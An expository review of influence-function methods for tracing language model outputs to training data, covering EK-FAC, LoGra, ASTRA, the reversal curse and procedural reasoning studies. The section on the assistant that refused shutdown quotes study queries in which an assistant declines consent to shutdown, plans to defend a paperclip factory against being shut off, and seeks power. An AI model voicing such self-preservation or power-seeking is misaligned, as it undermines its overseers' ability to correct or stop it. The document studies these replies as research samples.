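In a language model, a training sequence contains many tokens (words or pieces of words), and its gradient is a sum of outer products, one per token. The curvature therefore depends on how correlated the tokens' contributions are. If 512 tokens all contributed the same gradient, the curvature would be 512 times what it would be if their contributions were independent. Real text is somewhere in between, and the correlation varies by direction. Grosse and colleagues suggest that contributions related to a document's topic may stay correlated over long distances, while those related to grammar may be largely independent. They fitted $A$ and $S$ as though the tokens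 were independent, then measured the corrected eigenvalues on the gradient of the whole sequence. This gets the curvature right along each of EK-FAC's directions but still misses any interaction between them.

### What the approximation leaves out

EK-FAC approximates the curvature of each layer separately, ignoring interactions between layers. The influence score then becomes a sum of one score per layer, and each layer's score splits into one term per training token, so researchers can see which layers and which parts of a document contributed most. The token terms need careful interpretation, because a layer's activity at one token can contain information from earlier tokens.

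Grosse and colleagues also left out many of the model's parameters. A transformer, the architecture behind these language models, alternates attention layers, which move information between tokens, with multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers, which process each token separately. The researchers computed influence only for the MLP layers and held the attention parameters and word embeddings fixed. This simplification is reasonable because the MLP layers contain most of the parameters and earlier research had located factual knowledge there. But the method cannot detect any influence that passes through a change in attention, and Grosse and colleagues accept that they probably missed some patterns as a result.

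For the 1,000 by 1,000 layer, the two sets of eigenvectors and the corrected eigenvalues come to 3 million numbers, three times as many as the layer has weights. The ratio rises to 5.25 when a layer's input is four times as wide as its output or the reverse, as is common in MLP layers. To save memory in their largest models, Grosse and colleagues made a further approximation, dividing the curvature within each layer into blocks and ignoring the interactions between blocks.

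### Fewer gradients to compute

EK-FAC does nothing about the gradients of the training sequences. Grosse and colleagues tried two ways of reducing that cost.

One shortcut was to compute gradients only for sequences that share words with the query. The researchers ranked the training data with a version of BM25, a standard text-search formula that gives more credit for rare shared words than for common ones, and kept the top 10,000 sequences as candidates. This is quick, but it biases the results. It may miss sequences related to the query in meaning but not in wording, which would be the most useful for judging whether a model generalises. When two queries produce different influential sequences, the difference may also come from the word search rather than the model.

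The other was query batching, which searches unfiltered data but shares each pass through it among many queries. This works because a training sequence's gradient doesn't depend on the query, but the queries' inverse-Hessian-vector products must fit in memory together, and at full size only a handful would. Grosse and colleagues compressed each layer's product into a sum of 32 outer products, which for the 1,000 by 1,000 layer means storing 64,000 numbers instead of a million. On the 52-billion-parameter model, the compressed products gave almost the same scores as the full ones, and hundreds of queries could share a pass.

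They could still search only a fraction of the pretraining data. To decide how many sequences to scan, they used the distribution of the scores they had already computed to estimate how many random sequences they would need to find ten that scored as highly as the ten best from the word search. For most queries the answer was about 5 million. They scanned at least 10 million sequences of 512 tokens, or about 5 billion tokens. They expect that the unsearched data contained even more influential sequences.

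### How well EK-FAC matched slower methods

Grosse and colleagues judged EK-FAC by how well its scores predicted the PBRF, since retraining would have taken too much compute. They first tested small networks trained on tabular data, handwritten digits, clothing images and CIFAR-10, comparing scores for 500 random training examples and averaging over ten test examples. They then did the same for a language model with 810 million parameters, using five queries. In every case EK-FAC's correlation with the PBRF was comparable to LiSSA's, and both did better than the plain dot product of gradients. EK-FAC was orders of magnitude faster than LiSSA when there were several queries.

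This supports using EK-FAC in place of LiSSA, but it is weaker support for the scores from the largest models, because the check covered only the smallest of the study's four language models. That model had 810 million parameters, while the others had 6.4 billion, 22 billion and 52 billion. The extra division into blocks was for the larger models. Even for the smallest model, Grosse and colleagues could not be sure of finding the PBRF exactly, so they approximated it with many training steps.

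Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reported a similar comparison in *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization*. They trained a very small language model, with about 1.6 million parameters in its MLP and attention layers, on the Penn Treebank. For each of ten queries, they scored 500 training examples and used the result of a long conjugate gradient run as the correct answer.

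| Method | Spearman correlation with conjugate gradients | One-time setup | Time per query |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conjugate gradients | – | none | 15 minutes |
| EK-FAC | 0.61 | 70 minutes | 3.6 seconds |
| EK-FAC, MLP layers only | 0.52 | 68 minutes | 2.6 seconds |
| LiSSA | 0.52 | none | 75 minutes |
| Gradient dot product | 0.22 | none | 5.8 seconds |
| Arnoldi iteration | 0.07 | 201 minutes | 3.9 minutes |

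EK-FAC's setup took less time than a single LiSSA query, and by the fifth query its total time was also lower than that of conjugate gradients. LiSSA would reach the same answer as conjugate gradients if run long enough, so its correlation of 0.52 mostly reflects how far it was from finishing. Matching LiSSA is therefore a modest achievement in practice. The table also doesn't measure how well the methods predict the effects of retraining, because it compares them with another way of solving the same formula.

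The MLP-only result supports the claim that analysing the MLP layers alone gives a usable approximation in a tiny model. Bao and colleagues also conclude from it that the attention layers, with 25% of the parameters they analysed, account for only 14.5% of the total influence. But 14.5% is the relative fall in rank correlation, from 0.612 to 0.523, when they left attention out, and that doesn't measure attention's share of the influence.

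### Storing compressed gradients

Query batching makes a search feasible when all the queries are ready at the start. A later query requires another pass through the training data, unless the gradients have been saved to disk. Saving them at full size is impractical because the gradient of one sequence is as large as the model, about 16 gigabytes for a model with 8 billion parameters at two bytes each.

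The usual remedy is to project each gradient to a much shorter vector by multiplying it by a fixed matrix. Dot products between the short vectors approximate those between the original gradients. For a large model, however, the projection matrix itself becomes too large to be practical. Choe, Ahn and colleagues (2024), in *What is Your Data Worth to GPT?*, calculate that projecting the gradients of an 8-billion-parameter model down to about 4,000 numbers would take a 128-terabyte matrix.

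Their method, LoGra, uses the same outer-product structure as EK-FAC. It shortens the layer's inputs $a$ and output slopes $d$ separately, then takes the outer product of the two short vectors. This produces a projected gradient without ever storing the full gradient in memory. The projection matrices shrink from 128 terabytes to about one gigabyte. The curvature matrix for the projected gradients is small enough to invert directly, without K-FAC's independence assumption.

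Choe and colleagues ran LoGra on Llama3-8B-Instruct with a billion tokens of web text. The stored gradients took up 3.5 terabytes. Once the gradients were on disk, LoGra scored about 79,000 pairs of queries and training sequences per second on one A100, a data-centre GPU, while EK-FAC scored 12. The paper's headline figure of a 6,500-fold improvement comes from this comparison. Choe and colleagues estimate that EK-FAC would need 11,300 GPU hours to score the same data for 256 queries, or about $45,000 at the $4 an hour they quote.

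The headline figure leaves out the time LoGra takes to compute and store the gradients. At the reported speed, that takes about 59 hours for a billion tokens, and the 256 queries then take less than two hours. The total is roughly 185 times less than the estimate for EK-FAC, and the advantage grows with every further query. The comparison also puts EK-FAC at a disadvantage, because the baseline processed four queries per pass through the training data, whereas the compression that Grosse and colleagues used lets hundreds share a pass. LoGra's main advantage is that later queries don't require another pass through the training data.

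Choe and colleagues measured accuracy on models small enough to retrain, up to GPT-2. One measure was the linear datamodeling score. To compute it, researchers retrain the model on many random subsets of the data and predict each retrained model's output on a query by adding up the influence scores of the examples in its subset. The linear datamodeling score is the Spearman correlation between the predicted and actual outputs. LoGra did slightly worse than EK-FAC and noticeably better than the other methods tested, including gradient dot products.

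For Llama 3, the only check on accuracy was whether the top-ranked text resembled the model's output. Choe and colleagues did not have the model's training data, so they used a billion tokens from OpenWebText, a public collection, and assumed that most of them were among the 15 trillion tokens Llama 3 had trained on. A passage that LoGra ranks first may therefore never have been in the training set, and even if all the passages were, the search covered less than 0.01% of the training data. Choe and colleagues say that storage was the limit, and that the same hardware could have handled more than 100 billion tokens with a petabyte of disk space.

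### Whether better curvature gives better scores

These methods all trade accuracy in the curvature for speed. It is not obvious how much that matters, because influence functions rest on assumptions that fail in deep networks anyway, so a more exact Hessian might not make their predictions better. Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Better Hessians Matter*, using networks small enough that they could compute the true Hessian. They trained the networks on 1,617 eight-by-eight-pixel images of handwritten digits and retrained about 5,000 times per setting to compute linear datamodeling scores.

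More accurate curvature gave better scores. The full Hessian generally did best, with the Gauss-Newton Hessian close behind in most settings. Ignoring interactions between layers made the scores less accurate, EK-FAC reduced accuracy further, and K-FAC was the least accurate. The gaps were wider in deeper networks and narrowed as training approached convergence.

Hong and colleagues also broke down the total decline from the full Hessian to K-FAC by step. The table gives each step's share of the added curvature error and of the lost accuracy for a network with eight layers of 16 units. The negative number marks a step that slightly improved the scores.

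| Step | Curvature error, 10 epochs | Lost accuracy, 10 epochs | Curvature error, 1,000 epochs | Lost accuracy, 1,000 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the Hessian with Gauss-Newton | 3.5% | 71.6% | 0.04% | 5.2% |
| Ignore interactions between layers | 6.7% | 13.1% | 8.3% | 47.0% |
| Factor each layer (EK-FAC) | 29.6% | −2.3% | 50.7% | 8.7% |
| Drop the corrected eigenvalues (K-FAC) | 60.2% | 17.6% | 41.0% | 39.2% |

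K-FAC's wrong eigenvalues caused most of the curvature error in most of the settings tested, but never more than 46% of the loss in influence quality, although the paper's abstract says they cause most of both. The size of a curvature error is a poor guide to how much it reduces influence quality. After ten epochs (passes through the training data), switching to the Gauss-Newton Hessian added very little curvature error but caused nearly three-quarters of the loss in influence quality.

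That result complicates the PBRF account, which treats the Gauss-Newton Hessian as the right matrix and not a compromise. The Gauss-Newton Hessian may be right for the PBRF, but early in training the full Hessian predicted the results of retraining much better. The two matrices differ most when a model fits its data badly. Language models never come close to predicting every next word, so they could resemble the ten-epoch network more than the fully trained one. But Hong and colleagues note that the difference may shrink in very wide networks, and language models are very wide.

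EK-FAC corrects K-FAC's eigenvalues, so its users can disregard the loss they cause. At 1,000 epochs, ignoring interactions between layers caused about three-quarters of the remaining loss. Grosse and colleagues also ignored these interactions. It is unknown whether doing so causes as much loss in a transformer, because Hong and colleagues tested only small fully connected networks and say that the methods may not rank the same way elsewhere.

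### Using EK-FAC as a starting point

Spending more computing time on EK-FAC doesn't make its answer any more accurate, because the errors come from its assumptions. LiSSA has the opposite problem, since it approaches the right answer but very slowly. In *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products*, Andrew Wang, Elisa Nguyen and colleagues combine the two in an algorithm called ASTRA. It starts from EK-FAC's answer $x_0$ and repeatedly corrects it:

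$$x_{k+1} = x_k - \alpha\,(\hat G + \lambda I)^{-1}\left[(G + \lambda I)x_k - g\right].$$

Here $g$ is the query's gradient, $G$ is the Gauss-Newton Hessian estimated on a small batch of data, $\hat G$ is EK-FAC's approximation to it, and $\alpha$ is the step size. The term in square brackets measures how far the current answer is from solving the equation. LiSSA uses this term directly as its correction, so it makes little progress in directions with low curvature. ASTRA first divides the term by EK-FAC's estimate of the curvature, which enlarges the correction in those directions.

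In the earlier example with a curvature of 0.01, LiSSA reached only 64 after a hundred steps, when the correct value was 100. Suppose EK-FAC wrongly estimates that curvature as 0.02. With no damping or sampling noise and a step size of 1, ASTRA then starts at 50, moves to 75, then 87.5, and reaches 99.95 after ten steps. In the experiments, ASTRA needed a smaller step size but usually converged in fewer than 200 steps.

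ASTRA improved on EK-FAC in almost every setting, with linear datamodeling scores of around 0.5 in many of them. The gain was largest for a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, where EK-FAC needs additional assumptions. ASTRA reached 0.6 there and EK-FAC 0.25, but the 0.6 came from averaging the scores of several models trained with different random seeds, which is impractical when a model is too expensive to train more than once. The largest model in the paper was GPT-2, which the researchers fine-tuned 1,000 times to measure the effects of retraining.

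Andrew Wang and colleagues also found that directions of low curvature matter a great deal. The linear datamodeling score fell when they restricted the calculation to directions of high curvature, and rose as the solver made progress in the flatter ones. Stopping LiSSA early suppresses those flatter directions, which may partly explain why it has done badly in several published comparisons, sometimes worse than a plain dot product.

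The finding is in tension with Choe and colleagues' justification for projecting gradients. They argue that damping already reduces the contribution of low-curvature directions, so discarding them should do little harm. In their experiments, a projection that kept the highest-curvature directions worked better than a random one on the two image tasks but worse on GPT-2, so they used a random projection for Llama 3. They attribute the GPT-2 result to a curvature approximation that doesn't suit transformers, but losing useful low-curvature directions would also produce this result.

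It is also not settled how much curvature helps in a language model compared with using none. Grosse and colleagues' baseline was the dot product of the gradients, which favours training sequences with large gradients. Sindlinger and colleagues instead use the cosine of the angle between gradients, which removes the effect of their size, and cite 2026 work suggesting that this method works better than its simplicity would suggest. Some of EK-FAC's advantage in the earlier test could therefore have come from controlling gradient size.

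### Models that are pretrained and then fine-tuned

The models people talk to are trained in at least two stages, first pretraining on a large body of text and then fine-tuning on examples of the desired behaviour. Grosse and colleagues took many of their queries from conversations with a fine-tuned assistant but computed influence on smaller models that had only been pretrained. Their scores therefore concern how pretraining made a response possible, not why the fine-tuned assistant produced it.

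Bao and colleagues extended EK-FAC to both rounds. They assume that fine-tuning keeps the parameters close to their pretrained values, and represent this by adding a penalty of $\tfrac{\alpha}{2}\lVert\theta - \theta_{\text{pt}}\rVert^2$ to the fine-tuning loss, where $\theta_{\text{pt}}$ are the pretrained parameters. Extra weight on a pretraining example moves $\theta_{\text{pt}}$, and the penalty passes part of that movement on to the fine-tuned parameters $\theta_{\text{ft}}$. Up to a constant factor, the influence score is

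$$-\nabla L(z_{\text{test}}, \theta_{\text{ft}})^\top (H_{\text{ft}} + \alpha I)^{-1} H_{\text{pt}}^{-1} \nabla L(z, \theta_{\text{pt}}).$$

Read from right to left, the formula estimates how the example changes the pretrained model, how that alters the fine-tuned model, and how this in turn affects the query's loss. It needs two Hessians, one for pretraining and one for fine-tuning, and Bao and colleagues approximate both with EK-FAC.

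The penalty is used only in the calculation; nobody applied it when training the models. To defend it, Bao and colleagues measured two pairs of models and found that fine-tuning had moved the parameters by at most 8% of their original size. They also showed that with $\alpha$ at 0.0001 the penalty would have added only 0.018 and 0.005 to fine-tuning losses of 1.61 and 0.82. This shows that the penalty is compatible with the models, but a penalty this weak carries very little of a change in the pretrained parameters through to the fine-tuned ones. In a direction where the fine-tuning loss has a curvature of 0.01, only about 1% of the change would remain. Nearly all the estimated influence of pretraining must therefore come through directions where the fine-tuning loss is almost flat, and there the choice of $\alpha$ and damping matters most.

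The main test posed factual questions to BLOOMZ-560m, a fine-tuned model with 560 million parameters, and checked whether the scores ranked sentences stating the relevant fact near the top. With very light damping, the two-round method beat the version that uses only the fine-tuned model, as well as gradient dot products and BM25. With damping of 0.0001, the gradient-based methods performed about equally. Even the best results were far from perfect. A method can also do well on this test by finding a sentence that states the fact, whether or not removing that sentence would have changed the answer.

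The largest model analysed, dolly-v2-3b, has about 3 billion parameters. When asked where fortune cookies originated, it answered China. The most influential Wikipedia article was about fortune cookies and said that they are not a tradition in China and that a very similar cookie was made in Kyoto in the nineteenth century. The article is clearly relevant, but it contradicts the answer it supposedly encouraged.

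### Software and the scale reached by 2026

For several years, much of the difficulty was engineering, because large models run across many GPUs and software for influence functions often didn't work with the tools that make this possible. Choe and colleagues released LogIX, a package that collects gradients from existing training code with only a few added lines. *Bergson* (Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) reports that Kronfluence, which implements EK-FAC, can handle models up to Llama 3 8B, while the benchmarks of dattri, a library for comparing many methods, stop at the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2.

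Bergson, a library by Quirke and colleagues, supports K-FAC, EK-FAC and several alternatives, including TrackStar, which compresses gradients to search larger datasets. Users can store gradients on disk for later queries, as LoGra does, or score each training sequence as it is processed and keep only the scores. The second option needs little storage and no compression, but later queries require a new pass through the training data. In a speed test, Quirke and colleagues collected gradients from 10 million tokens for a 12-billion-parameter model, on up to 16 A100 GPUs. They used a larger model than Choe and colleagues did, but a hundredth of the data, and neither group came close to the 52 billion parameters and 5 billion tokens reached in 2023.

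*dattri-LLM* (2026) reports running 3.2 times faster on average than the fastest existing libraries without changing the scores. Part of its approach is to estimate which of two exact representations of a gradient will take less computation and use that one. The library can use either the full gradient or the vectors whose outer products add up to it. For a sequence of 100 tokens and the 1,000 by 1,000 layer, the full gradient has a million numbers and the vectors have 200,000. At 500 tokens the two are the same size.

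Influence scores that take less compute are not necessarily accurate. When Quirke and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 on Wikipedia text and retrained it 400 times on subsets of the data, EK-FAC had a linear datamodeling score of 0.26. They advise users to choose the method closest to unrolling that their compute allows. Unrolling differentiates through the training run itself.

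## What the estimates were taken to show about language models

Influence scores for models with billions of parameters are worth computing only if they reveal something about how those models generalise. A language model that solves a maths problem may have copied a solution from its training data or worked one out, and the answer alone doesn't show which. Grosse and colleagues argued that ranking the training text by influence could help distinguish the two. If the model copied, near-identical text should rank highest, but if it learned something more general, the top-ranked text may share only a theme or a method with the answer.

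### How many sequences an answer depends on

Grosse and colleagues measure a training sequence's influence as the estimated increase in the log-probability of the whole answer if one more copy of the sequence were added to the training data. This is the influence score with its sign reversed, so text that makes the answer more likely has a positive value. A value of 1 means the extra copy would make the answer about 2.7 times as likely, and a value of 0.1 means it would make the answer about 10% more likely.

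In the 52-billion-parameter model, Grosse and colleagues found that influence values above 0.1 were rare, and no sequence reached 1 for any of the eight queries they plotted. They concluded that these answers came from the combined effect of many sequences, because a typical answer contains far more information than any one sequence contributed. Influence was still very uneven. In the 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1% of sequences accounted for 12% to 52% of all positive influence, depending on the query. Grosse and colleagues call this a crude measure because it leaves out negative influence.

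The highest influence values roughly followed a power law, in which doubling the threshold always divides the number of sequences above it by the same factor. For some queries, the fitted distribution had such a heavy tail that its variance was infinite. A larger search could therefore find sequences far more influential than any already found.

"Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions" reports no clear case of copying in the assistant's ordinary answers. To check that the method could detect copying, the study included six queries that quote famous passages, and the 100 most influential training sequences for these queries all contained near-identical text. This is good evidence that the assistant wasn't reciting whole sentences in its ordinary answers. But low influence for each sequence is not evidence of originality, since the top sequence for the opening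 line of *Anna Karenina* contains the entire line and has an influence of only 0.009. This may be because the model has seen the line so often that another copy barely matters.

### From shared words to shared themes

*Tracing model outputs to the training data* (2023), the AI company Anthropic's summary of the study, calls the change with model size perhaps the most striking trend. The table gives examples from the smallest and largest models, with each sequence's influence in brackets.

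| Query | Sequence for the 810-million model | Sequence for the 52-billion model |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant rejects trading some harmlessness for helpfulness | Comment on parody that uses the phrase "race to the bottom" (0.681) | Article on designing safe objectives for AI agents (0.126) |
| Word problem about selling clips | Legal dispute over clips that secured a lift (0.411) | Step-by-step count of friends in a small network (0.081) |
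| Joke account of Justin Bieber as Canada's prime minister | Post about the band Nickelback, which the answer mentions (2.570) | Satire about Brexit on a Scottish island (0.096) |
| How economists measure inflation | Textbook passage naming the Consumer Price Index (0.122) | Quiz text naming the Consumer Price Index (0.055) |

For the Bieber query, all of the small model's top 50 sequences were connected to the exchange only by shared keywords. The large model's top 50 included political satire, fake news and parodies of public figures. For simple facts, however, even the small model's top sequences often contained the information needed for the answer.

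These examples are persuasive, but the researchers chose which ones to show. For the clips problem, they skipped five of the small model's sequences, which repeated meaningless tokens, and showed the large model's second sequence instead of its first. For a query about computer code, they showed the large model's third sequence, a Java version of the same algorithm, because it was interesting.

Grosse and colleagues also set aside sequences whose influence came almost entirely from one or two tokens, because these often looked irrelevant. They don't know whether such sequences reflect errors in the calculation or real influence. Leaving these sequences out makes the rankings look more sensible than they were. Crowdworkers found most of the top sequences for seven queries relevant, but they had been asked to interpret how each sequence related to the query, and people given that task will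 often find a connection.

The evidence from translation depends less on judgement. For each model size, Grosse and colleagues found the ten English sequences that most influenced each of two English queries. They then translated the queries into Korean and Turkish and measured the influence of the same sequences again. The influence almost vanished in the smallest model, but more of it remained in larger models. This is probably the best evidence that larger models connect text by meaning, because shared words can't explain much influence between English and Korean. However, it covers only two queries.

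The results by layer fit the same account. Averaged over 50 queries, influence was spread about equally across the lower, middle and upper layers of the largest model. For memorised quotations and simple facts, most of the influence was in the upper layers, nearest the output, while for maths, code and translation it was in the middle layers.

Grosse and colleagues then ranked sequences again using a third of the layers at a time. For the inflation query, the top sequences for the upper and lower thirds both named the Consumer Price Index. The top sequence for the middle third discussed consumer confidence, house prices and other economic indicators, but didn't mention the index. Many earlier studies had saved computation by scoring only the last layer, and may therefore have missed the more abstract connections. However, these results depend on EK-FAC ignoring interactions between layers,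 a simplification that Hong and colleagues found made the estimates less accurate in small networks.

### The assistant that refused to be shut down

In the first query Grosse and colleagues present, a user tells an AI assistant that an experiment is over and asks whether it consents to being shut down. The assistant refuses, saying that it would "prefer to continue existing and learning", that it enjoys living, and that it wants to go on for as long as possible.

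For the 810-million-parameter model, the top 20 sequences all shared short phrases with the exchange but had little or no other connection to it. One describes Anglican churches in colonial America that were accustomed to "existing under their own authority". Another concerns an Israeli government that had lost its majority and so had "no right to continue existing".

For the 52-billion-parameter model, the top-ranked sequence is a science-fiction scene in which a crew is about to leave Hal, their ship's computer, and one of them suspects that Hal is lonely. In the second, a man dying of thirst in the desert meets a snake. Among sequences found by word search, the top-ranked one presents a day of chronic illness as an argument between the sufferer's brain, bowels and other body parts.

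Grosse and colleagues see a common theme of wanting to continue when faced with death or termination. This fits the scene with Hal well but the desert passage less well, since the man at first accepts that he will die there. When they measured the influence of each predicted word in that passage, "monster" and "anything to drink" stood out. They consider these words relevant to the query, though the words are only loosely related to an assistant refusing shutdown.

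The pattern was clearer for two other queries. In one, the assistant planned to make as many paperclips as possible and to defend its factory against attempts to shut it down. In the other, it said its goal was to become superintelligent and gain power. Almost all of the largest model's top sequences for both queries were articles about the catastrophic risks of powerful AI. Many of those for the first discussed the paperclip scenario, a well-known thought experiment in AI safety.

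Grosse and colleagues concluded that the assistant was imitating characters and descriptions from its training data. They consider the results weak evidence against the alternative, that the model was planning and resisted shutdown because shutdown would prevent it from reaching some goal. If it were planning, they would have expected text about complex plans near the top of the rankings, and they found none. But they acknowledge that an ability to plan could come from many examples, none influential enough to stand out. The method is much better at detecting imitation of particular kinds of text than at detecting a general skill, so this result does little to distinguish imitation from planning.

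The scores also don't explain why the assistant refused instead of agreeing. They measure influence only on the probability of the refusal, and a story about a talking computer might raise the probability of any reply in a computer's voice, including one that agrees. The formula also allows measuring influence on the difference in log-probability between refusing and agreeing, which would address this.

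Even that would explain only the pretrained model's preference, not the fine-tuned assistant's. The assistant was also larger than the models Grosse and colleagues analysed, and since the rankings changed so much between 810 million and 52 billion parameters, they were unsure how far their conclusions applied to it.

### Word order as a test case

The finding about word order is easier to check because it led to a prediction that other researchers could test by training models. Grosse and colleagues noticed it in the rankings for the query "The first President of the United States was George Washington", where only the name counted as the answer. The top sequences all mentioned the office before the name.

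The researchers wrote new training sentences about invented facts and computed how much influence each would have. One query was "The first President of the Republic of Astrobia was Zorald Pfaff". Rewording the training sentence preserved its influence as long as the meaning stayed the same and the name came last. Putting the name first sharply reduced the influence. Deleting the words about the presidency from the reversed sentence did not change the influence that remained, so it came from the name alone. A test with an invented substance, "gleem", gave the same result.

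Translation showed a similar effect. For a query that translated English into Mandarin, most of the top 100 sequences also put the English first. Grosse and colleagues report that reversing the order cut their influence by at least a factor of ten. In the one example they print in full, influence fell only from 0.116 to 0.030, but the Mandarin text alone accounted for 0.020. Subtracting that from both figures gives a drop from 0.096 to 0.010, close to the reported factor.

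They suggested that a model processes the words it has already read starting in its lower layers, but works out the details of the next word in its upper layers. Training on "George Washington was the first President" would then change how the lower layers represent Washington, without changing the parts of the upper layers needed to produce his name. They cautioned that real training might still generalise across word orders in ways these local estimates miss.

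A month later, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) reported in *The Reversal Curse* that real training often fails in the same way. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'", with 30 paraphrases of each. The name always came first for some facts and the description for others. The table shows how often the largest version, with 175 billion parameters, answered new questions correctly.

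| Order in training | Question in the same order | Question in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

The training data also included other facts in both orders, to teach the model that such statements are reversible, but this didn't help. When the prompt itself contained the fact, GPT-3 reversed it almost perfectly, so the model can follow the logic and the failure lies in what it learns from training. Berglund and colleagues also found signs of the problem in questions about real people. GPT-4 named a celebrity's parent 79% of the time but, given the parent, named the celebrity only 33% of the time. They treat this result as tentative because they didn't know what GPT-4 had trained on.

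The result supports the influence estimates quite directly. Besides counting correct answers, Berglund and colleagues compared the log-probability of the right name with that of a random name from the training data, and found no detectable difference at any model size from 350 million to 175 billion parameters. Because the random names came from the same data, the comparison excludes any benefit from having seen the name in training. That benefit was the only influence left in the reversed sentences about Astrobia. The result also addresses part of Grosse and colleagues' caution, because models actually trained on a fact in one word order didn't learn it in the other either. The two groups were in contact, and each thanks a member of the other, but they used entirely different methods.

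The support is limited because Berglund and colleagues fine-tuned different models and didn't compute influence scores for them. They also confirmed only a coarse prediction, that one word order has an effect and the other has almost none. A plain dot product of gradients might have predicted the same thing, so the result is weak evidence that influence functions can correctly rank a million sequences that all have the helpful order.

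Later researchers mostly traced the failure to next-word prediction. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports about 80% accuracy on one reversal task for GLM, a model with a different training objective, and 0% for Llama. *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues, 2024) argues that even training on trillions of tokens doesn't remove the problem, because word frequencies are so uneven. It proposes training on reversed text as well, keeping names and other chosen phrases intact. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) reports that training on both orders made forward and reverse accuracy nearly identical, and attributes the failure to word order rather than a misunderstanding of inverse relations.

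*Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) adds theoretical support, proving under simplifying assumptions that training on facts in one order leaves the weights that would store the reverse at zero. Such results apply only where the reverse statement is valid, and *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that swapping A and B doesn't always produce a valid statement. For example, "a dog is a mammal" does not imply that a mammal is a dog.

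*The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) is the closest later test of Grosse and colleagues' explanation. With ordinary next-word training, the models still scored near 0% on reversed facts. Training them to fill in hidden words raised accuracy on the invented celebrities to 45% for a version of Gemma 3 with 4 billion parameters and to 86.4% for BERT, which can read text in both directions. Accuracy fell to zero when the training never hid the name that the reversed question asked for.

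Even in the models that succeeded, the internal representations of a fact and its reverse were far apart. Coda-Forno and colleagues suggest that these models store the two directions as separate entries, though the tests could have missed a more complicated link between them. Their suggestion agrees with Grosse and colleagues' idea that learning to read a name and learning to produce it are different.

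### Facts and procedures

In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024), presented at the 2025 International Conference on Learning Representations, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues used EK-FAC to investigate whether models retrieve the answers to maths problems or learn how to solve them. They studied two of Cohere's Command R models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters, and ranked 5 million pretraining documents containing about 2.5 billion tokens. Each model answered 40 factual questions and 40 reasoning questions. The reasoning questions covered two-step arithmetic, the slope between two points and simple linear equations.

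Unlike Grosse and colleagues, Ruis and colleagues took each query's gradient from the fine-tuned model that had produced the answer. They still took the training documents' gradients from the pretrained model, and they left out the fine-tuning data and the curvature of the fine-tuning loss.

A document that helped with one slope problem tended to help with others, even though the numbers differed. The same correlation appeared in the other reasoning tasks, with one exception among the four combinations of model and task. It did not appear for most factual questions. Similar wording could have produced the correlation, so Ruis and colleagues repeated the analysis with questions that looked like the maths problems but needed no reasoning. Most of these did not show it. The shared influence therefore seems to come mainly from the procedure, although some of it came from the way the answers laid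 out their steps.

The top-ranked documents supported the same conclusion. The top 100 included code or equations for calculating a slope for 16 of the 20 slope problems with the smaller model and for all 20 with the larger one. Answers to the reasoning questions almost never appeared in the top 500. Ruis and colleagues found an answer there twice for the smaller model, both times with its steps spread across different documents, and never for the larger one.

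Ruis and colleagues concluded that the models reason by drawing on procedural knowledge, meaning examples and descriptions of how to solve a kind of problem. The correlations are the strongest support because they cover all 5 million documents and don't depend on anyone reading them. The missing answers are weaker evidence because, for most of the reasoning questions, it is unclear whether the sample contained an answer that could have ranked near the top. When the researchers searched part of the remaining documents, they found individual steps for 13 of the 20 arithmetic problems but a complete answer for only one. For the slope and equation problems, they found only three steps.

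The factual results have a similar gap, with a document stating the answer appearing in the top 500 for 55% of the questions with the smaller model and 30% with the larger one. These rates are far above those for reasoning, but they are low for a method that is supposed to find where a model learned a fact. Some of the shortfall may come from the choice of questions. Each model had answered half of its questions incorrectly, and the larger model's questions were more obscure, such as the year Yale's Beinecke Library opened. The sample may also have lacked the relevant documents, and the percentages don't show how often the answer was in the sample but ranked too low.

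Ruis and colleagues also report that code is important for mathematical reasoning. Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites with much discussion of programming, supplied ten times as many of the top-ranked documents as its share of the training data would predict. But code was similarly common among the documents that most reduced the probability of the answers. The ranking therefore doesn't establish that more code would improve the answers, although code clearly affects them.

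They found that each document had less influence on reasoning than on factual answers, per unit of information in the answer, and took this as a sign that reasoning draws on a broader range of text. They acknowledged that reasoning might instead depend on rare documents missing from their sample, but considered this unlikely for such simple arithmetic. Another possible explanation is that the scores understate the influence of documents that teach reasoning, because they, like Grosse and colleagues, left out the attention layers, where earlier research had found that some forms of reasoning take place.

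## Whether the estimates predict what retraining does

Grosse and colleagues checked their language-model scores against the PBRF because retraining would have taken too much compute. But someone who traces an answer to a document usually wants to know what the model would have done if it had been trained without that document. Researchers disagree about how well influence functions predict this in deep networks. Retraining is also an unreliable standard, because training the same network twice on the same data produces two different models.

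### One example against the random seed

A random seed sets a network's starting parameters and the order of its training data. K and Søgaard (2021), in *Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples*, measured how much such choices change the results of leave-one-out retraining. They trained a small convolutional network to tell handwritten 0s from 1s, using 1,000 training images and 200 test images. For each test image, they measured the effect of removing each training image, then repeated the measurements after changing only the starting parameters, the data order or the batch size. The table gives the average Spearman correlation between the two sets of results and, when the starting parameters differ, the overlap between their top tenths. Two random rankings would overlap by 10%.

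| Method | Different start | Different data order | Different batch size | Overlap of top tenth, different start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out retraining | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.12 | 19% |
| Influence function | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.01 | 26% |
| TracIn | 0.83 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 56% |
| Cosine between gradients | 0.87 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 55% |

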